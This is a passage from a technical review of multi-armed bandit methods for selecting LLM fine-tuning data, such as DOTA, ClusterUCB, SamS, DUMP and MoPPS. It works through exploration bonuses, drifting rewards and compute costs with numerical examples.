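Step 7 covers all the clusters because $N$ appears in every score. Picking one arm slightly raises the bonuses of all the others in UCB1, but lowers them in DOTA from the third pick on. This happens in DOTA because $\alpha$ falls faster than the logarithm rises.

### A worked example

Suppose DOTA has picked each of the four clusters once. Then $N = 4$ and $\alpha = 4/5$, and every cluster has a bonus of 0.94. Cluster A has the highest average, so DOTA picks it, but the new batch is weaker and A's average falls from 1.2 to 1.0.

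| Cluster | Average after 4 picks | QS score | Average after 5 picks | QS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 2.14 | 1.0 | 1.69 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.84 | 0.9 | 1.75 |
| C | 0.3 | 1.24 | 0.3 | 1.15 |
| D | −0.4 | 0.54 | −0.4 | 0.45 |

A's bonus is now 0.69 and B's is 0.85, which puts B ahead. If the averages stay the same, the next picks after B are A, A and B. C is never picked again, because after seven picks its score is below 1.0, and A's score cannot fall that low. UCB1 would return to C after eight picks.

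Now suppose a change of units makes every PFP value 30 times larger. After five picks, A's average is 30 and B's is 27, but the bonuses are still 0.69 and 0.85. A leads by 30.69 to 27.85, so DOTA picks A again and keeps picking it as long as its average stays about that high. The balance between exploration and exploitation therefore depends on the typical size of PFP, which grows with the length of the answers.

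### How fast the bonus fades

The next table gives the bonus for 125 clusters, the number Zhang and colleagues used for HH-RLHF. The last column shows UCB1's bonus for an arm that has been picked once.

| Total picks | $\alpha$ | DOTA, never picked | DOTA, picked once | UCB1, picked once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 0.99 | 3.08 | 2.18 | 3.11 |
| 250 | 0.50 | 1.65 | 1.17 | 3.32 |
| 500 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 3.53 |
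| 1,000 | 0.125 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 3.72 |
| 5,000 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 4.13 |

After 1,000 picks, even a cluster that DOTA has never tried has a bonus of only 0.46. PFP can reach tens of nats for a single pair, and a cluster average can reach 14 if the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, as in the earlier example. With averages this far apart, the bonus hardly affects the choice after the first hundred or so picks.

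For their choice of $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues cite *Bootstrapping Upper Confidence Bound* (Hao, Wen and colleagues, 2019), which describes a different method. That paper sets its own $\alpha$ to $1/(t+1)$ in round $t$, which is DOTA's expression with 1 in place of the number of clusters. Its $\alpha$ is a confidence level, the accepted chance that an arm's true mean lies above its upper bound, so a smaller $\alpha$ gives a higher bound. For rewards with a spread of about 1, the standard bonus at this level is $\sqrt{2\ln(t+1)/n}$ after $n$ picks of the arm. For an arm picked once, the bonus grows from 3.1 after 125 rounds to 3.7 after 1,000.

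DOTA uses nearly the same expression as a multiplier, which has the opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues want exploration to fade, so the formula does what they intend. But the cited paper does not support this use, and that paper's regret bounds don't apply.

### What the printed algorithm leaves open

The algorithm sets all pick counts to zero and then selects the cluster with the highest score. No cluster has a score yet, because $\ln N$ is the logarithm of zero and every average is zero divided by zero. After one pick, $\ln 1 = 0$, so the bonus is zero for every cluster, and all but one still have no average.

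The obvious solution is to sample every cluster once before using the scores. The introduction to the DOTA paper describes something like this, and the greedy baseline in its experiments explicitly begins with such a pass, but the algorithm doesn't include one. An implementation might instead treat a missing average as zero. If one of the first clusters then had an average of 14, no untried cluster could outscore it after 22 picks, at least until its questions ran out, and more than 100 of the 125 clusters would still be untried. If the first averages were all negative, the untried clusters would score higher and DOTA would work its way through them.

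The number of questions per round is also missing. It strongly affects how the bonus fades, because $N$ is the number of picks, while the quota is measured in pairs. With a pool of 200,000 questions and a quota of 30 percent, an iteration needs 60,000 pairs.

| Questions per pick | Picks in the first iteration | Final bonus of a never-picked cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 480 | 125 | 3.08 |
| 128 | 469 | 0.93 |
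| 16 | 3,750 | 0.14 |

Small batches normally help a bandit by letting it react sooner to what it learns, but in DOTA they also use up the exploration bonus while the training set is still small. The text describes $T_j$ as the frequency of sampled questions, although the algorithm and the update formula both add one per pick. If $T_j$ counted questions, the bonus of an untried cluster would fall to about 0.01 by the end of the first iteration.

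The algorithm also doesn't specify what happens when a cluster runs out of questions. An average cluster in this pool has 1,600 questions, or about 13 batches of 128. If the bonus is negligible and DOTA drops exhausted clusters, it will empty the best cluster, move on to the next, and fill its quota from about 38 clusters. The limited size of the clusters, rather than the exploration bonus, would then provide some variety.

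The experiments suggest that the bonus mattered in practice. Zhang and colleagues report that greedy cluster selection was 1.9 to 2.3 points less accurate than DOTA on objective tasks. If the cluster averages were many nats apart and the bonus was below 1, the two rules should have chosen nearly the same questions. Perhaps the averages were closer together than in these examples, the batches were large, or the code rescaled PFP before adding the bonus. The scoring step in DOTA's code would show whether it rescales PFP, and a log of the picks for each cluster would show how much it explored.

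### Why UCB1's guarantee does not carry over

DOTA's rewards violate both of Auer and colleagues' assumptions about rewards, because PFP has no upper or lower limit and training changes each cluster's mean PFP between iterations.

The guarantee also requires an arm's bonus to keep growing while the arm is not chosen. This ensures that UCB1 will eventually retry the best arm even if it does badly on its first try. DOTA's bonus for an unchosen cluster shrinks towards zero, so one unlucky batch can exclude the cluster for good. Greedy selection has the same flaw, which would make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds if the rounds continued indefinitely.

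How likely this is depends on the noise in a batch. In the earlier example, the scores within a cluster had a standard deviation of about 47, so the average of 128 pairs has a standard error of about 4.2. With that much noise, the standard bonus after one pick would be about 13 when $N = 125$ and about 15 when $N = 1{,}000$. DOTA's bonus in the same two cases is 2.2 and 0.33. Both are smaller than the standard error they should allow for, so the rule would often mistake a good cluster with a poor first batch for a bad one.

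Even a valid guarantee would be of limited use, because the goal here is not to always pick the best arm, and a cluster of 1,600 questions cannot supply a training set of 60,000 pairs. To keep the data varied, Zhang and colleagues want the bonus to reduce the priority of clusters that DOTA has already sampled heavily. But the factor $\alpha$ weakens this effect over time. A fading bonus makes sense for finding the best cluster, since the averages become more reliable, whereas the need for variety probably grows as the training set fills with similar pairs.

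### ClusterUCB and the search for the best examples

ClusterUCB, the method for selecting fine-tuning data, uses its bandit to search for the examples with the highest influence on a target task. Wang and colleagues write the problem as dividing the scoring budget $\mathcal{B}$, 20 percent of the pool, among the clusters to maximize

$$\sum_c b_c \, P_c(I \ge \tau), \qquad \sum_c b_c = \mathcal{B},$$

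where $b_c$ is the number of examples scored in cluster $c$, $I$ is an example's influence, and $\tau$ is the lowest influence in the true top 5 percent. The quantity that matters is the share of a cluster's examples above the threshold. Suppose one cluster has an average influence of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and another has an average of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.10. If influence follows a normal distribution and the threshold is 0.20, the first cluster has almost no examples above it, while about 7 percent of the second cluster qualifies.

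The threshold is unknown, so ClusterUCB ranks clusters by their average plus one standard deviation. In the example, the sums are 0.12 and 0.15, which correctly ranks the second cluster higher. Despite the method's name, this sum isn't a confidence bound, because a cluster's standard deviation doesn't shrink as the sample grows. The rule therefore gives no bonus for being uncertain about a cluster. Multiplying every influence by 30 also multiplies every sum by 30, so the ranking stays the same.

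ClusterUCB explores through a cold start, which uses the first 5 percent of its budget on random examples from all clusters, in proportion to their size. In the main experiments, it scored about 4,100 of the pool's 407,740 examples this way, or 27 per cluster on average. After the cold start, it always draws from the cluster with the highest sum.

Wang and colleagues varied the share of the budget used for the cold start. Without a cold start, ClusterUCB found far fewer of the top examples because it concentrated on a few clusters and missed others that contained many of them. It found the most with a cold start of 5 percent and gradually fewer as the share grew. At 100 percent, where the whole budget goes to random draws, it found very few. A little exploration at the start was therefore enough, at least for clusters whose members have similar gradients.

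They also trained LLaMA-2-7B on the selected examples. They combined ClusterUCB with two existing ways of measuring influence. LESS scores the examples once, using several checkpoints from a trial run, and Dynamic rescores them before each training epoch. As a control, they scored a random 20 percent of the pool and kept the best examples from it.

| Selection | MMLU | TydiQA | GSM8K | HumanEval | Average |
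|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 45.3 | 48.5 | 19.7 | 16.5 | 32.5 |
| LESS, whole pool scored | 47.0 | 53.2 | 27.3 | 17.7 | 36.3 |
| LESS, random 20% scored | 45.9 | 52.2 | 23.8 | 16.3 | 34.6 |
| LESS, ClusterUCB | 47.8 | 53.7 | 28.0 | 17.6 | 36.8 |
| Dynamic, whole pool scored | 47.8 | 57.6 | 27.5 | 19.2 | 38.0 |
| Dynamic, random 20% scored | 46.7 | 54.9 | 26.7 | 17.9 | 36.6 |
| Dynamic, ClusterUCB | 47.9 | 57.4 | 27.4 | 17.7 | 37.6 |

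ClusterUCB roughly matched the results of scoring the whole pool. It beat the random control by 2.2 points with LESS and by 1.0 point with Dynamic, although the Dynamic version did not beat it on HumanEval. With a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, ClusterUCB again came close to full scoring, but the LESS version did no better than random selection on HumanEval.

These gains are modest considering that, for MMLU, ClusterUCB found almost four times as many of the top examples as picking clusters at random did. The gap in influence is much smaller, with ClusterUCB's examples having 97 percent of the total influence of the true top set and those from random clusters having 73 percent. Random picking misses most of the best examples but finds others that are nearly as good. A bandit for preference data could likewise gain little from finding the very best pairs if many clusters contain pairs of similar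 value.

ClusterUCB also saves less than 80 percent of the computation, despite its 20 percent budget, because it needs a gradient for every example to form the clusters. Dynamic uses four scoring passes. The ClusterUCB version runs the first on the whole pool and the other three on 20 percent each, so it computes 1.6 passes' worth of gradients instead of 4. DOTA avoids the initial gradient computation by clustering text embeddings.

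### Rescaling, minimum visits and caps

The simplest fix for DOTA's dependence on scale is to replace each pair's PFP with its percentile among all pairs scored in the current iteration. Every reward then lies between 0 and 1, so a few extreme pairs can no longer dominate an average. Percentiles keep the order of the pairs, so pairs with very long answers would still tend to rank at the extremes. Dividing PFP by answer length would also shrink the numbers and remove much of the length effect, but it would change which pairs count as valuable.

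DOTA's formula for $\alpha$ works quite well on this scale. If differences between clusters again account for 10 percent of the variance, the cluster averages have a standard deviation of about 0.09. With batches of 128 and 469 picks, a cluster one standard deviation above the mean would get about six picks and a cluster one standard deviation below it about two, so DOTA would favour the better clusters without neglecting the rest. When raw scores are many nats apart, the same formula is close to greedy selection.

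Another option is to derive the bonus from the observed noise. If $s_j$ is the standard deviation of PFP in cluster $j$ and $n_j$ is the number of pairs it has produced, a bonus of $s_j\sqrt{2 \ln N / n_j}$ scales with the scores. It also accounts for batch size, because a large batch reduces the uncertainty more than a small one. However, clusters with long answers tend to have widely varying PFP and would be explored more for that reason alone.

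Hao and colleagues extend this idea by estimating the bonus from the whole distribution of an arm's rewards. Their method subtracts the average from each reward, flips the signs of the differences at random, and averages the results. It repeats the flipping and averaging many times and uses a high quantile of these averages as the main part of the bonus. Suppose an arm's rewards are 2, 5 and 11. The differences from the average are −4, −1 and 5, and the eight possible sign patterns give averages from −3.33 to 3.33. One of the eight exceeds 2.67, so at a confidence level of 1/8 this part of the bonus is 2.67. If the rewards were 30 times larger, it would be 80.

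For arms with about ten rewards or fewer, this quantile is too small, so Hao and colleagues add a correction. The correction requires a rough bound on the error in the average, so the developer still needs some idea of the scale. With the correction, they prove a regret bound that doesn't require rewards to have a fixed range. The proof assumes that rewards are distributed symmetrically around their mean, which may not be true of PFP, and that the means stay constant.

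A bonus of this kind can't be computed for a cluster without data, so a developer should also set a minimum number of visits. One batch of 128 from each of 125 clusters would take 16,000 pairs, more than a quarter of the quota of 60,000. A cold start like ClusterUCB's, at 5 percent of the quota, would take 3,000 pairs, or 24 per cluster. With the noise assumed above, an average over 24 pairs has a standard error of about 10, compared with a standard deviation of 16 between clusters. That is precise enough to identify very poor clusters but not to rank the good ones, so the bandit would still need a working bonus afterwards. The cold-start pairs wouldn't be wasted, because DOTA trains on everything it generates.

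Limiting how much of each cluster the bandit may use is a more direct way to get a varied training set. With a cap of 60 percent of a cluster's questions, the bandit would have to draw on at least 63 clusters of average size, instead of 38, to fill a quota of 60,000. The cap guarantees this spread whatever the scale of PFP, so the exploration bonus is needed only to find the better clusters. A developer would still have to choose the cap by experiment. A cap of 30 percent would leave the bandit no choice, because it would have to take 30 percent of every cluster to fill the quota.

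## Rewards that drift during training, and bandit rules that allow for it

DOTA's selection rule uses a cluster's past scores to predict its next ones. This is reasonable within an iteration, because the target model doesn't change until the quota is full, but less reasonable across iterations, because training on a cluster should lower its score.

For each pair in the training set, the implicit reward margin is exactly $\beta$ times the amount by which the pair's PFP has fallen since the last refresh. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 0.5 means that PFP has fallen by 5. Because DPO raises these margins, it lowers the pairs' PFP.

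In the next iteration, however, the target model writes new answers, and their scores depend on how training generalizes. Suppose a question has one good and one bad answer, each a single token, and the model gives the good one with probability $p$. Two sampled answers differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, in which case PFP is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$. If they are the same, PFP is 0.

| Probability of the good answer | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
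|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average PFP | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0 | −0.44 | −0.28 |

Training that raises $p$ from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the score, as intended. But the score rises when $p$ goes from 0.05 to 0.2, and again from 0.8 to 0.95, as the model more often gives the good answer both times. A question the model has fully mastered scores 0, which is higher than the score of a question it still gets wrong a fifth of the time. The scores of hard questions therefore usually drift down, but not always.

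The rewards of clusters that DOTA hasn't picked also change, because all questions share the same model. Training on Python questions probably affects the model's answers to JavaScript questions. Bandit theory calls an arm rested if its reward changes only when the algorithm picks it, and restless if its reward changes regardless, and clusters of questions have features of both.

### Stale averages in DOTA

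Zhang and colleagues' published algorithm sets the clusters' pick counts to zero and empties their records only once, before the first iteration. Each later iteration starts with an empty training set but keeps the old counts and records, so a cluster's average mixes scores from different versions of the target model.

Suppose a cluster has produced eight batches with an average score of 4, and training has since reduced its value to 0. A second cluster has a value of 2, and its average score is also 2. The next table leaves out exploration bonuses and shows how many batches DOTA draws from the first cluster before that cluster's average drops below 2.

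| Weight of the eight old batches | Average after $n$ new batches | Wasted batches |
|---|---|---|
| Full | $32/(8+n)$ | 9 |
| Half | $16/(4+n)$ | 5 |
| None | 0 | 1 |

If the developer gives the old batches full weight, the averages become equal after eight new batches, and the choice changes only after a ninth. If the developer discards the old batches, one new batch is enough to show that the cluster has lost its value.

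Nine wasted batches matter little in an iteration of 469, the number from the earlier example with 128 questions per batch. But if 25 favourite clusters lose their value in the same way, 225 batches are wasted, almost half of the iteration. The target model still trains on the pairs from these batches, so the only waste is that the rival would have provided better ones.

The opposite mistake is harder to correct. A cluster with low scores in the first iteration may become valuable later, for example because the model has learned enough to give a good answer occasionally. DOTA can detect this only by picking the cluster again, and the old average makes that less likely. The bonus helps little because the counts also carry over. In the same example, a cluster with four picks has a bonus of 0.42 at the start of the second iteration and, if DOTA does not pick it during that iteration, 0.22 at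 the start of the third.

Stale averages can also cause some accidental exploration, because a general decline in rewards makes neglected clusters look better than they are. Suppose clusters A and B have averages of 10 and 9 from eight batches each, and training then lowers the value of both by 3. After five more batches from A, its average is 8.85, so DOTA switches to B, whose average still includes only the old, higher scores.

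DOTA could instead recalculate the scores of old pairs with the current model, but PFP would then require extra computation, because the old answers would have to be run through the model again. The recalculated scores would also still be for answers from an earlier model, whereas the bandit has to estimate how new answers would score.

Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy rose in each of the three iterations, but they don't compare the printed algorithm with a version that resets its records. It is therefore unknown how much stale averages hurt performance.

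The remedy is fairly simple because DOTA trains only between iterations, so the developer knows exactly when the scores change. The old records can keep some weight, depending on how much the clusters drift. If batch averages have a standard deviation of $v$ around a cluster's true mean, and training shifts that mean by a random amount with standard deviation $d$, then $n$ old batches are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{1/n + d^2/v^2}$$

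new ones. With $v = 4.2$, as in the earlier example, eight old batches are worth about 5.5 new batches if $d = 1$, 1.6 if $d = 3$, and 0.6 if $d = 5$. A developer could estimate $d$ by sampling some clusters again after the first training run. If all clusters decline together, the developer should also subtract the average decline from the old scores.

### Discounted and sliding-window UCB

Some bandit rules are designed for rewards that change at unknown times. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) analysed discounted UCB, which Kocsis and Szepesvári had proposed earlier, and introduced sliding-window UCB.

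Discounted UCB multiplies the weight of every past reward by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 in each round. An arm's average and its effective number of picks become

$$\bar{\mu}_t(a) = \frac{1}{n_t(a)} \sum_{s \le t:\, a_s = a} \gamma^{\,t-s}\, r_s, \qquad n_t(a) = \sum_{s \le t:\, a_s = a} \gamma^{\,t-s},$$

where $r_s$ is the reward in round $s$. The exploration bonus has the same form as in UCB1, but it uses the discounted counts. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward from 100 rounds ago has 37 percent of the weight of a new one. The effective count of an unpicked arm shrinks towards zero, which makes its bonus grow until the rule tries the arm again. In DOTA, the bonus of a neglected cluster shrinks instead.

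Sliding-window UCB uses only the last $\tau$ rounds. Both rules have to keep exploring, which raises their regret. If the number of changes is known and fixed, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, rather than with its logarithm, as in UCB1. Garivier and Moulines prove that no rule can do much better when rewards may change abruptly.

Neither rule suits DOTA without adjustment. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the weights of all past rounds add up to at most 100, which is less than one batch for each of 125 clusters. A factor of 0.998 would raise the limit to 500, or four batches per cluster, but it would still gradually discard good data during an iteration, while the model isn't changing. Applying one larger discount between iterations avoids this.

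To describe gradual change, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) limit the total amount by which the mean rewards may change, instead of the number of changes. *Actor-Curator* (2026), which uses bandits to choose training problems in reinforcement learning, cites their paper.

### Rotting bandits

*Rotting Bandits* (Levine, Crammer and Mannor, 2017) studies arms whose mean rewards stay the same or fall as the algorithm picks them. Suppose arm A gives rewards of 10, 8, 6 and 4 on its first four picks, and arm B gives 7, 6, 5 and 4. Picking A four times yields 28. The best sequence of four picks is A twice, then B, then either arm, for a total of 31.

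The best player in this setting always picks the arm with the highest current value, so it switches when that arm's value falls below another's. This models question selection better than picking the same arm forever, and it also encourages varied data.

An algorithm has to estimate each arm's current value from noisy rewards. Levine and colleagues average each arm's last $M$ rewards and pick the arm with the highest average. The window counts only picks of that arm, so it doesn't empty while the algorithm uses other arms. A smaller $M$ follows the decline more closely but leaves more noise in the average.

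PFP doesn't fit the rotting bandit model within an iteration, because the target model stays the same until all the pairs are ready. The hundredth batch from a cluster has the same expected PFP as the first, even if it adds almost nothing new to the training set, so a rotting bandit would stay with the best cluster. A score like ActiveDPO's falls as similar pairs accumulate, and the bandit could use that decline to decide when to switch clusters.

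The assumption also fails between iterations, because training on other clusters can lower a cluster's value or raise it, as in the example where $p$ rises from 0.05 to 0.2. If a cluster gains value while it isn't being picked, the rule has no exploration bonus that would cause it to be sampled again.

### Active exploration and SamS

A system can avoid stale averages by estimating a question's value from the current model instead of from past scores. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023) is an early step in this direction. To reduce the number of comparisons people have to make, its algorithm chooses which questions to collect preferences on.

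The algorithm has an upper and a lower bound, $U$ and $L$, on the value of each answer $a$ to each question $x$, where the value is the answer's chance of beating a random alternative. It picks the question with the largest gap:

$$x_t = \arg\max_x \Big( \max_a U_t(x,a) - \max_a L_t(x,a) \Big).$$

Suppose the best answer to one question has a value between 0.5 and 0.9, and the best answer to another has a value between 0.85 and 0.95. UCB1 would pick the second question because its upper bound is higher. This rule instead picks the first because its range is wider, 0.4 compared with 0.1. The aim is a model that answers every question well, so there is little point in asking about a question when the value of its best answer is nearly certain.

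The theoretical version uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two question-answer pairs are. A comparison on one question then also narrows the bounds for similar questions. DOTA's clusters are meant to do the same, but the kernel doesn't need fixed boundaries between groups. Mehta and colleagues prove that the loss on the worst question falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that people's preferences stay fixed while the algorithm learns them, so it doesn't cover a reward that depends on a changing model.

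For language models, they replace the kernel with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. If the probability of an answer varies widely between runs, the model is uncertain about it. The system draws a large batch of questions, samples several answers to each, and requests labels only for the questions with the widest gaps. These estimates can't become outdated because they always come from the current model. However, the system still has to generate answers for every candidate question, so it saves only on labeling.

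Mehta and colleagues compared this method with uniform selection in eight experiments on GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B. It usually did better, especially late in training. They call the results somewhat noisy, with high standard errors, because they could run each experiment only a few times.

*Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (Huang, Ban and colleagues, 2025) introduced SamS, which learns to predict the value of a preference pair. SamS treats each pair in a batch of 64 as an arm and keeps 32 for training.

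1. The target model processes all 64 pairs, as it would in ordinary DPO.
2. SamS condenses the model's internal activations for each pair into a vector.
3. A network predicts the pair's benefit from this vector, and another network predicts the error in that estimate.
4. SamS adds the two outputs, with an adjustable weight on the error, and keeps the 32 pairs with the highest sums.
5. The optimizer updates the target model on those pairs. The next batch then shows how much the loss has fallen, and SamS uses this to train its two networks.

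The activations change with the target model, so the predictions can change even when a pair's text stays the same. This lets SamS track drifting rewards without keeping an average for each arm.

The measured benefit has two parts. One is the fall in loss from one batch to the next, which is the same for every pair in a batch and partly reflects which questions are in the next batch. The other is larger for pairs with a large implicit margin and a chosen answer to which the target model assigns a low probability.

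The network that predicts the first network's error is meant to provide exploration, but it learns the signed error, which is the actual benefit minus the predicted benefit. If the first network predicts 0.6 for pairs that turn out to be worth 0.5, the error network learns to output −0.1, which makes such pairs less likely to be chosen. An exploration bonus in UCB, by contrast, is never negative. The error network therefore at least partly corrects the first network, and its effect on exploration is uncertain.

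The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two of the models in the experiments.

| Training pairs | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.8% | 40.3% |
| Random half of each batch | 25.2% | 37.5% |
| Half chosen by SamS | 33.6% | 42.2% |

The gain over random selection was 8.4 points for Mistral and 4.7 for Llama. When Huang and colleagues reversed 20 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF, Pythia-2.8B reached a test accuracy of about 64 percent with SamS and 58 percent without it.

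SamS starts with labelled pairs, so it doesn't reduce the number of answers that have to be generated, and its runtime was about the same as ordinary DPO's. To choose questions before the model answers them, a developer would have to predict the benefit from the question alone. The target model's activations on the question might work for this, and they would be up to date at every iteration, unlike DOTA's clusters.

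### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Drifting rewards have received more attention in reinforcement learning on mathematics and logic problems. A program can check the final answers to these problems, so the bandit reward depends on whether answers are correct instead of on a preference score such as PFP. The model also changes after every batch, so a bandit that always gave old results full weight would soon be badly out of date.

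*Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) and *DUMP* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) choose among groups of problems. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called MoPPS to choose individual problems.

| Method | Arm | Bandit reward | Update | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Evolving Curriculum | Difficulty level or problem type | Mean absolute advantage | Moving average | Random, favouring high averages |
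| DUMP | Data source or difficulty level | Mean absolute advantage | Mean of the last 300 values | Random, favouring high UCB scores |
| MoPPS | Single problem | Correct or incorrect answers | Bayesian estimate of the success rate | Thompson sampling |

The advantage comes from GRPO, a common training method in which the model writes several answers to each problem. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a correct answer earns 1, an incorrect one earns 0, and the model succeeds with probability $p$, the mean absolute advantage is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is 1 at a success rate of 50 percent, 0.6 at 90 percent, and 0 when the model always succeeds or always fails. A bandit that maximizes the mean absolute advantage therefore chooses problems of medium difficulty and stops choosing them once the model has mastered them.

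The argument for this score, like the one for PFP, starts from the size of the gradient. The gradient for an answer is its advantage times the gradient of its log-probability. Chen and colleagues use only the advantage, so the score is incomplete, but the advantage does scale the gradient. Unlike DPO's weight right after a refresh, it also differs from one problem to the next. For correct-or-incorrect rewards, the score stays between 0 and 1, which suits UCB much better than PFP's unbounded range.

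**Self-Evolving Curriculum.** After each batch, the method updates the value $Q$ of each category $c$ in that batch:

$$Q_{t+1}(c) = \alpha\, r_t(c) + (1-\alpha)\, Q_t(c).$$

Here $r_t(c)$ is the latest mean absolute advantage, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly old results lose weight. The time to switch no longer depends on the number of old batches. In the earlier example, with an old value of 4, a current value of 0 and a rival at 2, switching would take two batches with $\alpha = 0.5$ and seven with $\alpha = 0.1$.

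The method then draws categories with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q(c)/\tau}$, where the temperature $\tau$ controls exploration. If two categories have values of 0.8 and 0.4 and the temperature is 0.2, the first gets 88 percent of the draws and the second gets 12 percent. Every category keeps some chance of selection, so the method can detect when a rarely drawn one has become useful.

Chen and colleagues compared it with a random order on puzzles and mathematics. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did better on eight of nine test sets, with the clearest gains on puzzles harder than any in training. Its accuracy on hard Zebra puzzles rose from 28.5 to 34.5 percent. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on six test sets and got worse on three. The smaller model's largest relative gain was 33 percent, on the AIME 2024 competition, where its score rose from 7.5 to 10 percent, a difference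 of less than one problem out of 30. The reported scores come from each run's best checkpoint, which tends to inflate the results for all the methods.

The categories came with the data. Chen and colleagues suggest embedding clusters as a possible extension, which would make the method similar to DOTA.

DUMP adds a UCB1 bonus to the mean of the last 300 absolute advantages from each data source. The model writes 16 answers per problem, so 300 values cover about 19 problems, or roughly two training steps when 12 sources share a batch of 128 problems. The mean follows the drift closely, but the sample counts in the bonus cover the whole run. Discounted UCB gives older data less weight in both the mean and the counts, so a source that hasn't been sampled for a long time gets a larger bonus than it would in DUMP.

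DUMP makes up for some of this by drawing sources at random, with higher probabilities for higher scores. Wang and colleagues compared this with the strict UCB rule, which always takes the source with the highest score. On the two hardest levels of a logic puzzle, the strict rule reached average rewards of −0.91 and −1.38 after 100 steps, while the weighted random draws reached −0.66 and −1.16. Their regret bound applies to the strict rule with fixed mean rewards, so it doesn't cover the random draws or the drift that DUMP is designed for.

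Their proof that absolute advantage measures how much the model can learn also contains a mistake. It treats the average size of the individual gradients as a lower bound on the size of their average, but that quantity is an upper bound, because gradients that point in different directions partly cancel. The score is a reasonable heuristic, but the proof doesn't show that it is more than a heuristic.

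In the main test, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 15 sources of logic problems. Wang and colleagues report that DUMP raised the average test reward from 0.90 with uniform sampling to 1.17. The 15 results they list for uniform sampling do average 0.90, but those for DUMP average 1.02, so the gain is probably 0.12, not 0.27. A correct answer earns 2 on this scale and a wrong one −1.5. DUMP did better than uniform sampling on nine sources, worse on four, and the same on two. On mathematics, the average rose from −0.59 to −0.43, and both averages match the individual results.

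A single question makes a poor arm in DOTA, but reinforcement learning can reuse the same question many times, and each use gives several correct-or-incorrect results. MoPPS, by Qu and colleagues, estimates a question's unknown success rate from these results by Bayesian inference.

The textbook way to estimate a success rate starts with a Beta distribution over its possible values, with parameters $a$ and $b$. After $s$ correct answers out of $k$, the parameters become $a+s$ and $b+k-s$. If the model keeps changing, the old counts have to shrink over time, or the estimate will become outdated, like an average in DOTA.

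Thompson sampling, a bandit rule from 1933, draws one random value from each arm's distribution and acts as if these values were true. Suppose we want problems with a success rate near 50 percent, and every distribution starts flat, with $a = b = 1$. A problem answered correctly 8 times out of 16 has about a 60 percent chance of drawing a value between 0.4 and 0.6. An untried problem has a 20 percent chance, and one answered correctly all 16 times has almost none. The rule mostly picks problems known to be suitable but regularly tries unfamiliar ones, without a separate bonus for exploration.

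On Countdown, a number puzzle, training was 1.8 times as fast with MoPPS as with uniform selection. Qu and colleagues also compared MoPPS with dynamic sampling, which generates answers to more problems than it needs and discards those whose answers are all right or all wrong. MoPPS achieved similar accuracy with 21 percent as many generated answers. DOTA aims for the same kind of reduction.

*Ladders of Thought* (2026) also applies the idea to distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's written reasoning. It uses a bandit to choose among groups of reasoning examples as the smaller model improves.

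In preference training, the best way to discount old scores depends on how often the model changes. A moving average would suit the online DPO of Guo and colleagues, which updates the model after every batch. DOTA updates its model only after tens of thousands of pairs, so it would probably be enough to reduce the weight of old scores and reset the pick counts at each iteration.

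## What selection costs and what it saves

Each iteration uses compute to generate answers, score them, select questions or pairs, and train the model. The next table compares the strategies at a budget of 30 percent, where 100 percent is the work for the full question pool.

| Strategy | Generation and reward scoring | Selection | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 100% | None | 100% |
| Top-scoring selection | 100% | Ranks all pairs | 30% |
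| Uniform selection | 30% | Random draw | 30% |
| Bandit (DOTA) | 30%, plus the warm-up sample | Embeds and clusters the questions, updates cluster scores | 30% |

Zhang and colleagues report the total cost in EFLOPs, units of $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations. Their version of top-scoring selection ranks the pairs by PFP.

| Strategy | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-3-4B | Qwen-3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 19.80 | 10.95 | 6.31 |
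| Top-scoring selection | 10.80 | 6.47 | 3.52 |
| Bandit | 5.97 | 3.42 | 1.88 |
| Uniform selection | 5.82 | 3.29 | 1.76 |

SeRA and *Less is More* also require answers to every question in the pool, so they use about as much compute as top-scoring selection (10.89 and 11.29 for Llama-3-8B).

### Splitting the total

A bar chart in the DOTA paper divides the cost into training, data generation and other work, while the table of results gives only totals. Two of these totals are enough to estimate the parts. Let $G$ be the cost of generating and scoring answers for the whole pool, and $T$ the cost of training on all the pairs. For Llama-3-8B, leaving out the small cost of selection,

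$$G + T = 19.80, \qquad G + 0.3\,T = 10.80.$$

Subtracting gives $0.7\,T = 9.00$, so $T$ is about 12.9 and $G$ about 6.9. The total for uniform selection should then be $0.3\,(G + T) = 5.94$, close to the reported 5.82.

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-3-4B | Qwen-3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, $T$ | 12.9 | 6.4 | 4.0 |
| Generation and scoring, $G$ | 6.9 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Share of $G$ in the total | 35% | 42% | 37% |
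| Expected cost of uniform selection | 5.94 | 3.29 | 1.89 |
| Reported cost of uniform selection | 5.82 | 3.29 | 1.76 |

The agreement in the last two rows confirms that cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of questions. It doesn't test the split between $G$ and $T$, because any values with the same sum would give the same expected cost.

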